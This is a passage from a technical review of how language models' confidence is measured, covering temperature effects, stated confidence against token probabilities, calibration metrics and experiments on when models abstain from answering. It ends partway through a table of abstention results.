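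The base model's rise appears in both analyses, so it is probably real. Base models tend to spread their probability over more answers than instruction-tuned ones, so temperature can change more of their answers. For the other three models, Cacioli concludes that temperature changes accuracy without changing how well confidence tracks it. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. Accuracy had rank correlations with temperature of −0.82 to −1.00 in these models, but a rank correlation shows only how consistently accuracy fell, not how far. If it fell by just a point or two between T = 0.3 and T = 1, most of the answers were probably the same, and confidence should be about as informative as before.

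### A forecasting model at ten temperatures

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that, unlike those above, had to state its confidence. The model, EF-8B, is a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters that the company Eternis trained to forecast news events. Each prompt contained a question, usually with extracts from news articles, and asked for a short answer and the probability that it was right. The model attempted each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures, making 29,600 attempts in all.

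| | T = 0.2 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 37% | 32.8% |
| Average stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sample agreement | 65.9% | 30.1% |
| Different answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Attempts with a readable answer | 100% | 92% |

Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6. Above that temperature, the model began to produce malformed output. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, losing 8% of answers this way would lower accuracy from 37% to 34%, which is most of the observed drop.

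Sample agreement, here the share of a question's ten attempts that gave the most common answer, fell steadily over the whole temperature range. The last figure, 30.1% at T = 2, is probably too low, because accuracy at that temperature was 32.8%. All the right answers to a question mean the same thing, so accuracy should never exceed agreement. Either the grouping separated some answers with the same meaning or the two percentages used different sets of attempts. This doesn't cast much doubt on the decline itself, since agreement should fall as sampling becomes noisier.

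Accuracy held steady even as the answers became much more varied, which is more surprising. Perhaps most of the new variety came on questions the model was already getting wrong, so one wrong answer replaced another. Sarfati and colleagues found that EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. A model that can copy an answer from its prompt may do so at almost any temperature. The base model in Cacioli's study had to recall its answers, and its accuracy fell considerably.

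Stated confidence held a steady average of 50%, but this was about 13 points above accuracy up to T = 1.6, so the steadiness did not indicate good calibration. The ECE was 0.126 at T = 0.4, 0.118 at T = 0.8, 0.122 at T = 1.2 and 0.107 at T = 1.6. At each of these temperatures, roughly 22% of the stated probabilities were above 0.9, and only about 72% of the answers given with that much confidence were right.

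A related experiment suggests why stated confidence moved so little. Sarfati and colleagues compared the confidence that EF-32B, a larger model from the same family, stated when it answered without reasoning and when it reasoned freely. The average for each question was nearly the same in both conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If the prompt largely determines the stated number, random changes in the reasoning will not affect it much. But EF-32B is a different model, and the experiment did not vary the temperature.

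### What temperature does to each measure

If the software records the original logits, the sampling temperature does not affect the evidence margin for a one-token answer or the probability of any given answer, although the model gives low-probability answers more often at a higher temperature. When a model reasons before answering, its final logits depend on that reasoning, so changing the temperature can change the margin. Sequence log-probability is stable only for a fixed piece of text. Its AUROC can change whenever the temperature changes the answers, so a comparison between models should use the same temperature for all of them.

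P(True) is computed in a separate step after the answer, so the temperature used to sample the answer does not affect it directly. Temperature can affect it indirectly when the prompt also includes several of the model's own samples, because a higher temperature makes those samples more varied. Temperature affects a linear probe's output only by changing the text the model has written before the probe reads its activations.

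Sample agreement depends directly on temperature. For a one-token answer with two options and a margin of m, the expected share of samples that give the leading answer at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)). The table compares a fairly easy question with a harder one.

| Temperature | Share for a margin of 2 | Share for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

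With ten samples, both questions would usually show complete agreement at T = 0.1. At T = 5, the expected shares differ by 0.07 (0.599 against 0.525), but the share in ten samples has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so chance would often reverse their order. Agreement separates the questions best at a temperature between these extremes. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern when models graded other models' answers. Calibration was worst at T = 0 and best near 0.7 for most models.

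An agreement of 66% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sampling temperature. EF-8B's agreement was above its average stated confidence at T = 0.2 and below it at T = 2. Someone who treated agreement as the model's real confidence would conclude that the model understates its confidence at T = 0.2 and overstates it at T = 2, although the stated numbers barely changed. Choosing a temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy would make agreement right only on average, much like a constant confidence of 37%.

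### One stated number or the average of many

A model's stated confidence consists of tokens, so it is sampled in the same way as the answer. Suppose a model has settled on an answer and will state its confidence as "90%" with probability 0.5, "80%" with probability 0.3 and "50%" with probability 0.2. At T = 1, a single sample gives one of these three numbers, and their weighted average is 79%. Always taking the most likely number would give 90%.

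| Temperature | Chance of "90%" | Chance of "80%" | Chance of "50%" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 76% |

The average depends on the temperature here because the most likely number is also the highest. In a symmetric distribution, a higher temperature would widen the spread without changing the average, so EF-8B's flat average across temperatures doesn't show that repeated attempts at the same question gave similar numbers.

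Averaging improves the expected Brier score by exactly the variance of the stated numbers. If p is a single draw, p̄ the average over the distribution and y the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − variance of p

In the example at T = 1, the variance is 0.023. If the answer is right, a single draw has an expected Brier score of 0.067 and the average has a score of 0.044. If it is wrong, the scores are 0.647 and 0.624. Averaging improves the score by the variance in both cases, so the gain comes from removing sampling noise and doesn't require the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

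Averaging can also help rank answers. Cacioli cites a finding from *Rescaling confidence* that more than 78% of the numbers models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of three round values, which leaves many answers tied. Two answers with a stated confidence of 90% may come from different distributions. For example, the model might give "90%" a probability of 0.95 for one answer and only 0.5 for the other. Averaging would separate the two answers, but this would improve AUROC only if the difference is related to correctness.

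Estimating the average by repetition takes several runs. At T = 1 in the example, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points for one draw, 9 for an average of three and 5 for an average of ten. Sarfati and colleagues averaged three runs per prompt when they tested how removing a news article changed EF-8B's forecast, and they treated a change of more than 5 points as a large effect. If the model's stated numbers varied as much as in the example, the difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of 12 points even if no article were removed. They also ran the original prompts through the same process as a control, which this kind of comparison needs.

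Resampling the whole response can change both the answer and the confidence the model states. Averaging 90% for one answer with 40% for another does not give the model's confidence in either. To measure only the variation in stated confidence, a researcher has to keep the question, the reasoning and the answer fixed and resample the number.

When the confidence number is a single token, a researcher can read its whole distribution from the logits without repeated sampling. Sarfati and colleagues did this for answers rather than confidence numbers. They left EF-32B's reasoning empty, read the probabilities of its possible answers from the logits, and compared them with the frequencies of sampled answers. The correlation was 0.982, and the logits also revealed plausible answers that never appeared in 50 samples. A number such as "0.85" usually takes several tokens, so its probability is the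 product of several token probabilities, and a researcher would have to follow each likely continuation to calculate the average.

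## Comparisons of stated confidence with internal probability

A model's stated confidence in an answer is usually only weakly related to the probability it assigns to that answer. In small open models, stated confidence is also far too high on hard questions. The size of these differences depends partly on the prompt, the scale and how researchers compute the probability.

### Hard and easy questions

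Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited the reliability of small open models under five prompt wordings. Their main results cover five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the probability of the answer letter, then asked each model in a separate step how likely its answer was to be right.

On MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions have ten options, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, depending on the model. It was also 25 to 60 points above the average answer probability.

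| Model | Share right | ECE, answer probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The answer probabilities were far from perfectly calibrated, especially Gemma's, but they were better calibrated than stated confidence for every model. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, stated confidence was still well above both accuracy and answer probability.

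On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated. One would expect this if stated confidence hardly varies, because a constant number is well calibrated only when it happens to match accuracy.

Other small models do state nearly the same number every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven such models 524 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 0. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidence numbers were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a number below 50. In the median model, log-probability explained only about 6% of the variation in stated confidence. The stated numbers had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68, which came from the few replies below the ceiling.

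Cacioli concludes that the models have information about individual questions but lose it when they state a number. The evidence is a correlation of 0.50 between a question's difficulty and the seven models' average stated confidence. But that average is made of stated numbers, so those numbers must contain some of the information. Each model's rare low numbers probably tend to fall on hard questions, and averaging the seven models combines them.

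Some replies contain no readable number. With one prompt wording, Mistral gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film-review sentences in the audit. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best of three prompts got a readable number from SmolVLM in one of five trials. Leaving out unreadable replies can bias a comparison. In Cacioli's study, they were more common for right answers (18.8%) than for wrong ones (10.1%).

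### Why reported correlations range from −0.14 to 0.99

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The correlation across individual answers averaged only 0.135. Two other studies, one on translation and one on reasoning, report much lower and much higher figures, but they measured different things.

| Task | Internal measure | Each data point | Correlation |
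|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Answer probability | One answer | 0.135 on average |
| Classification | Answer probability | Average for a model, task and prompt | 0.48 |
| Translation | Token probability or entropy | One token | −0.14 to 0.19 |
| Reasoning | Probabilities of words such as "Wait" | Probably the average for a confidence level | 0.80 to 0.99 |

The high figures come from Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Oops, Wait*, covers four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and examines the words that open paragraphs in a reasoning trace. In one model, "Wait" had an average probability of 15% at the start of paragraphs in traces that led to right answers and 26% in traces that led to wrong ones. "Therefore" was more probable in traces that led to right answers. For each trace, the researchers subtracted the total probability of the words associated with errors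 from that of the words associated with right answers. They compared the result with the model's stated confidence, which it chose from ten phrases between "almost no chance" and "almost certain".

Hwang and colleagues used a different internal measure, so this result doesn't show that stated confidence follows the answer probability. The correlations were also probably calculated from averages, one for each confidence level the model used, rather than from individual traces. One of them, 0.797, was not statistically significant, which would be impossible with the study's 230 questions as separate data points but is normal with five or six.

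Averaging traces within each confidence level can produce a strong correlation from a weak one. If the correlation across single traces is 0.2 and 230 traces are divided equally among six confidence levels, each average covers about 38 traces. This removes most of the variation unrelated to confidence, and the correlation across the six averages is about 0.78. If the correlation across single traces were 0.3, the correlation across the averages would be about 0.89.

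The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where averaging both measures for each combination of model, task and prompt raised the correlation from 0.135 to 0.48. Much of this increase arose because instruction-tuned models had higher values on both measures than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero. Someone deciding which answers to check needs the correlation for individual answers.

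Even among individual answers, a narrow range of either measure lowers the correlation. If a model states 95% for nearly every answer, its stated confidence has almost no variation to correlate with the answer probability, and the same problem arises if nearly every answer probability is close to 1. A regression by Zhang and colleagues accounted for half of the variation in the correlation across settings. A wider spread of stated confidence was associated with a higher correlation, but also with a larger distance between the two measures. Spreading the stated numbers out may therefore help to rank answers without bringing stated confidence closer to the answer probability.

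Changing the prompt affected the models' stated confidence scores more than it affected how accurately those scores reflected internal confidence. When all the worked examples in a prompt had the same confidence score, the models' own scores tended to bunch together. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the answer probability. Asking the models to state confidence that reflected their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

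*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested five ways of asking two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, how reliable each part of their translations was. The translations were from English into five languages, and human annotators had marked the errors. The best method asked for a number for every word, and these numbers had an average correlation with token probability of 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B.

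In translation, synonyms split the probability between them, so a correct word can have a low token probability. Every token in a word also received the same stated score, although the last tokens of a long word are often easy to predict from the first. The models rated each translation in a new prompt that didn't identify it as their own, so their stated confidence was closer to a review of someone else's text than to a report on how they had chosen their words.

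Both kinds of measure detected errors better than chance, though poorly. On the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, the internal measures averaged 0.12 to 0.13 and the stated measures 0.10 to 0.17. Random flagging scored 0.04 to 0.06. Since the two kinds of measure were nearly unrelated, they may detect different errors, and using both might find more than using either alone.

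### Which answer the two scores describe

A fair comparison requires the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label to refer to the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call this the alignment rule. Suppose a model answers that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch* and states a confidence of 80%. If a researcher then computes the probability of the reference answer, "George Eliot", the two numbers refer to different claims, and a gap between them can't show whether the model reports its confidence faithfully. When Kim and Kang made this substitution in the prompt that had produced the answers, their token scores fell by 0.46 on average.

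A marking error can have a similar effect. The models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on a science exam scored between 71% and 90% when they answered directly. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, their accuracy appeared to fall to between 10% and 20%, mostly because the marking program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Compared with those scores, almost any confidence measure would have looked far too high.

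Measurements that follow the alignment rule can still differ greatly. Kim and Kang took one answer per question from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations. They kept the answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. Their token score is the sequence log-probability converted to a probability per token.

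| Measure | Average | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.702 | 0.433 |

On average, stated confidence ranked the answers better after the bare question, while the token score ranked them better after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the measure with the higher AUROC switched between the two prompts, and the change was larger than chance would explain.

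The average ECE of the token scores hardly changed, but the scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Which prompt gave the better ECE therefore depended on accuracy. In 8 combinations, the prompt also changed which measure was better calibrated.

Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, rather than from the request for a confidence number. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.153 higher than the token score's when the prompt was a plain question, 0.019 lower when that instruction was added, and 0.055 lower with the full confidence prompt. As in the forced-decoding experiments, a model may be about to answer a plain question with a full sentence, which would lower the token score of a bare name.

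Kim and Kang recommend computing the token score in the prompt where someone will use it. For a model deciding whether to give its own answer, that is the prompt that produced the answer, and the token score was somewhat better at ranking there. The choice of prompt matters less for lettered questions, where the measure with the higher AUROC never changed. But lettered questions also require choosing which tokens to count. In the audit, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that normalising the probabilities over the answer letters changed the ECE by 0.149 on average.

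Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers and asked only for a probability. For TriviaQA questions with several accepted names, the models gave the standard name 0.114 more confidence than another correct name. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one from another model, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number.

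### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, arithmetic problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

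Ties in stated confidence limit how finely a user can separate answers. If half of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 95, a user who wants to check the least reliable quarter of that half can't use stated confidence to choose them.

Dai and Wang asked the models to state their confidence on other scales and compared the results using meta-d'. They added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for this test. Averaging their figures over the seven models gives the following.

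| Scale | Meta-d' | Ratio of meta-d' to d' |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it. The evidence is less solid than this agreement suggests, because they don't fit meta-d' in the standard way. They count a reply as highly confident if its stated confidence is above 90% of the scale's range (95% in a second analysis), and put the resulting type-2 rates into the formula for d'. Barrett and colleagues reject that calculation because the result changes with the cut-off.

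The 90% cut-off also leaves a different set of numbers above it on different scales: only the top number on the scales from 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, 19 and 20 on the scale from 0 to 20, and 91 to 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. A short scale could therefore score badly because the analysis leaves out most of its numbers. AUROC uses every number and would be a fairer test.

This problem also affects Dai and Wang's experiment with a scale from 60 to 100. Every model's ratio fell on this scale, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.92 to 0.69. Dai and Wang found that the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. But a reply of 95 counts as high confidence on the usual scale and as low confidence on this one, where the 90% cut-off is 96. This change in the cut-off could account for part of the drop.

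The preference for round numbers is well supported and doesn't depend on meta-d'. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 77% of the time, although they make up only about a fifth of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the smaller of two Qwen3 models gave numbers clearly outside the range in 21% of its replies.

### Reading the probabilities of the digits

When a model states the same confidence for two answers, the logits behind the stated number can distinguish them without repeated sampling. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats each whole number from 0 to 100 as one token, so a single softmax gives a probability for every confidence level. The average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities, is a finer-grained score than the stated number.

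Some models write each digit as a separate token. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average over the possible digits at each of the two positions:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose a model writes "95". For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the second, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 4, so the graded confidence is 91. This is approximate because the second digit's probabilities are conditional on the first digit being 9. The formula also doesn't handle an answer of 100, which would matter for a model like Gemini.

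Qwen3-32B stated 8 to 12 different confidence values on each of four classification datasets, and this method raised that number to at least 630. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, however, and ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234). The digits evidently separate many tied answers, but most of these new distinctions have little to do with which answers are right. The digits also show only which numbers the model might have written; finding out how it computes them requires intervening on its activations.

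Finer values can still help in setting a threshold. To reach 98% accuracy on one set of film reviews, a user would have to reject 39.7% of the answers with the stated numbers, compared with 28.1% with the graded score. This example overstates the graded score's advantage, because the next lower threshold on the stated numbers gave 97.9% accuracy and rejected only 23.6% of the answers.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. A common summary plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected and takes the area under the curve. If a method gives only a few thresholds, joining the points with straight lines assumes intermediate results that no user could obtain, so steps are correct in this case. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests of five existing methods, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines and last with steps. Its score fell from 0.808 to 0.683, while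 the score for token probability stayed at 0.723.

### The case for stated confidence

Stated confidence is available even when a company hides token probabilities, and it can be useful even if poorly calibrated. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a number from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. Each method used its own prompt, so some of the gain may have come from better answers rather than from the weighting.

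Tian and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for stated confidence in 2023, using models trained on human feedback, but they compared stated confidence with the frequencies of sampled answers. Later comparisons with token probabilities have had mixed results. Kim and Kang used the same kind of confidence prompt as Tian and colleagues with five models and found that the token score had the lower average ECE in every context they tried. They also cite Ni and colleagues, who found in 2024 that token probabilities were better for less common questions. In contrast, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that stated confidence was better for Qwen3-32B on both ECE (0.235 against 0.283) and AUROC (0.661 against 0.623).

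Considering more than one answer improves the stated numbers, and this part of the original finding has held up well. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared a single confidence number, two guesses with a probability each, and probabilities for all possible answers that had to sum to one. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.263 with a single number to 0.178 with two guesses and 0.136 with all answers, while its accuracy stayed between 71% and 72%. Its AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and 0.760, so the change did more than lower the numbers overall. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, listing all the answers cut the ECE from 0.425 to 0.202 but raised AUROC only from 0.658 to 0.670.

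Some of the better calibration comes from rescaling the stated probabilities so that they sum to one. When Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement from the prompt and instead divided GPT-4.1's numbers by their total, ECE was even lower, at 0.109, though AUROC was also slightly lower, at 0.750. These comparisons cover only different ways of asking for confidence, so they don't show whether the best of them would beat token probabilities.

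Reasoning models often give their answer tokens a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right, which strengthens the case for asking them to state their confidence. Wang and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 in which reasoning led to more precise stated confidence on hard tasks. But stated confidence can be more informative without being an estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right. This was also true of four reasoning models.

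Thinking for longer may not help further. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash increasing budgets of reasoning tokens and found that overconfidence grew. But the model's task was to guess whether scientists had assigned low, medium, high or very high confidence to statements from United Nations climate reports, not to rate its own answers. "Overconfidence" here means guessing a higher label than the scientists gave, which could happen even if the model's confidence in its own guesses was well calibrated.

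Lacombe and colleagues suggest that access to information matters more than reasoning, because a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time without web search and 89.3% with it. But the reports are public and print the label next to each statement, so the model may have just looked up the labels.

In Cacioli's study, the one reasoning model stated lower confidence after longer traces, with a rank correlation of −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty. This is compatible with the climate result because Cacioli left the trace length up to the model, which may write more when it is unsure, whereas Lacombe and colleagues set the reasoning budget. A direct test would vary the budget on the same questions and compare the model's stated confidence in its own answers with their accuracy.

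## Experiments on abstaining and on shifting the standard for answering

A model that is allowed to decline a question must base that decision on some signal. Stated confidence and answer probability are only weakly related, so experiments can test which one predicts whether the model declines, and whether changing the signal or the instructions changes its decision.

### Four models with the option to abstain

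In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four options: the right answer, a similar wrong answer, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For example, a question about who won an engineering award included "Golden Gate" as an option. In the first phase, each model had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of that answer after applying a calibration temperature. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

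The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. The researchers tested whether confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in the second. Confidence from the second phase would have been a poor predictor, because any probability assigned to abstaining leaves less for the answers.

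| Model | Right, no option to abstain | Abstained | Right when it answered | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

The fourth column is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers. The paper gives 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which don't match those counts. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that respond to this kind of prompt.

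The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. It comes from a regression in which

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence)))

so that the threshold is −b₀/b₁ when confidence is the only predictor. For GPT-4o, raising confidence by 0.1 lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points near the threshold. The figure of 77% comes from a regression that also includes difficulty. The published coefficients for confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, give a threshold of only 56%, although adding difficulty should hardly change it. The higher figure fits the behaviour better. GPT-4o's average confidence was close to its accuracy of 64%, so with a threshold of 56% it would probably have answered most of the questions.

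Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than three alternatives: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, how well Wikipedia summaries matched the question, and a numerical summary of the question's wording. The last two measures were crude, because the Wikipedia search failed on 32% of the questions and the wording summary kept only 23% of the variation between questions. Confidence still left most of the behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

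GPT-4o's accuracy also rose little for the number of questions it declined to answer. It answered 43% of the questions, with 69% accuracy. If it had answered the 43% with the highest answer probability, its accuracy would have been about 82%, assuming that confidence has the same spread for right and wrong answers, as in the simplest signal detection model. The comparison is approximate, partly because GPT-4o sometimes preferred a different answer in the second phase.

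Stated confidence predicted abstention about as well as the answer probability did, even though it was worse at identifying right answers. For GPT-4o, with the other predictors included, the pseudo-R² was 0.153 with the answer probability, 0.148 with stated confidence and 0.215 with both. For Gemma, stated confidence was the better predictor (0.175 against 0.143). In all four models, each measure improved the prediction when added to the other, so neither can be the whole signal behind the decision to abstain.

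Calibrated answer probabilities predicted abstention better than raw ones. For GPT-4o, the raw probabilities had a pseudo-R² of only 0.063. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that calibrated probabilities better reflect the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation is that raw probabilities crowd together near 1, where a smooth curve can't separate them. The researchers found the same difference after putting both measures on a common scale, but doing so doesn't remove the crowding.

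### Two values for the same AUROC

In the paper, GPT-4o's answer probability separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90 on the 1,000 questions used for the calibration results, but 0.746 on the separate set of 1,000 questions used in the main experiment. The other models show the same drop.

| Model | AUROC reported with calibration | AUROC on the main questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
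|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.83 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.89 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the researchers fitted only a single temperature, which has little effect on ranking. The higher figures may score all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. An unrelated option such as "Golden Gate" would be easy to identify as wrong and would raise the AUROC. The lower figures are the ones to use for judging whether a model's confidence in its own answer tracks correctness. A later test of GPT-4o on 2,000 SimpleQA questions gave almost the same value, 0.742.

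### Steering Gemma towards answering

A correlation between confidence and abstention could come from something else that affects both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's activations directly in the third phase. Using the prompt with the option to abstain, they measured how far the most probable answer was ahead of abstaining for each question. They selected 25 questions with a large lead and 25 with a small one, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, and used the average difference in activations between the two groups as a steering direction. They then added this direction to, or subtracted it from, the activations at the last token of the prompt for 500 other questions.

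| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | No steering | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 28.2% | 7.0% |
| Right when it answered | 59.2% | not given | 53.7% |

The two steered columns are averages over layers 30 to 40. The direction clearly has a causal effect on abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in being right, because the researchers built it from the lead over abstaining. A direction that represented only a preference for answering over abstaining would separate the same two groups and have the same effect.

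Steering does not seem to have been very selective. Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 93% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The extra answers were right about 51% of the time, compared with 59% for the answers it gave under the strongest low-confidence steering.

A further analysis estimated that 67.1% of the steering's effect came from a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26.2% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The probability shift measures the change in abstaining's lead over the answers, so it would account for much of the effect of any direction that changed abstention, whatever the direction represented.

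### Thresholds set in the prompt

The fourth phase changed the instruction rather than the activations. Under the new instruction, the model had to estimate privately how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that estimate was above a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed its confidence. In GPT-4o, both confidence and the threshold had strong effects, but the switch was gradual and in the wrong place. The fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

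1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with confidence in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this comes to about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained when the instruction required an answer.

| Model | Weight on confidence | Threshold for abstaining half the time at 80% confidence | Rise in threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect compliance | 1.00 | 80% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 86 points |
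| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 81 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 46 points |

The last column follows from the fitted steepness of each model's switch from answering to abstaining. DeepSeek has a weight close to 1, and Kumaran and colleagues single it out as near the ideal, but it responded least to the instruction. Even moving the threshold from 0 to 100% would not raise its abstention rate from 20% to 80%. The third column leaves out the regression's difficulty term, which is equivalent to assuming a question that GPT-4o never got right. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's figure would be about 96%.

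With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Choosing the prompt this way makes a threshold effect almost certain. The experiment also found that Gemma abstained on the questions where its confidence was low, which this choice of prompt does not guarantee.

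### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

The first study did not explain why stated confidence was poor at identifying right answers but good at predicting abstention. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tests whether stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer.

The models first answered a question and, in a separate prompt, stated their confidence. Another prompt then showed them the question and their answer and asked whether to give that answer to a user or withhold it. The earlier prompts did not mention this choice. Kumaran used AUROC to compare how well each measure of confidence predicted abstention and correctness. Stated confidence predicted abstention better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt wording and confidence format. For calibrated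 answer probability, the average difference across 23 combinations was indistinguishable from zero.

The next table gives the AUROCs on SimpleQA for the four models that answered without reasoning. They stated their confidence with one of ten phrases.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Answer probability: correctness | Answer probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
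| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
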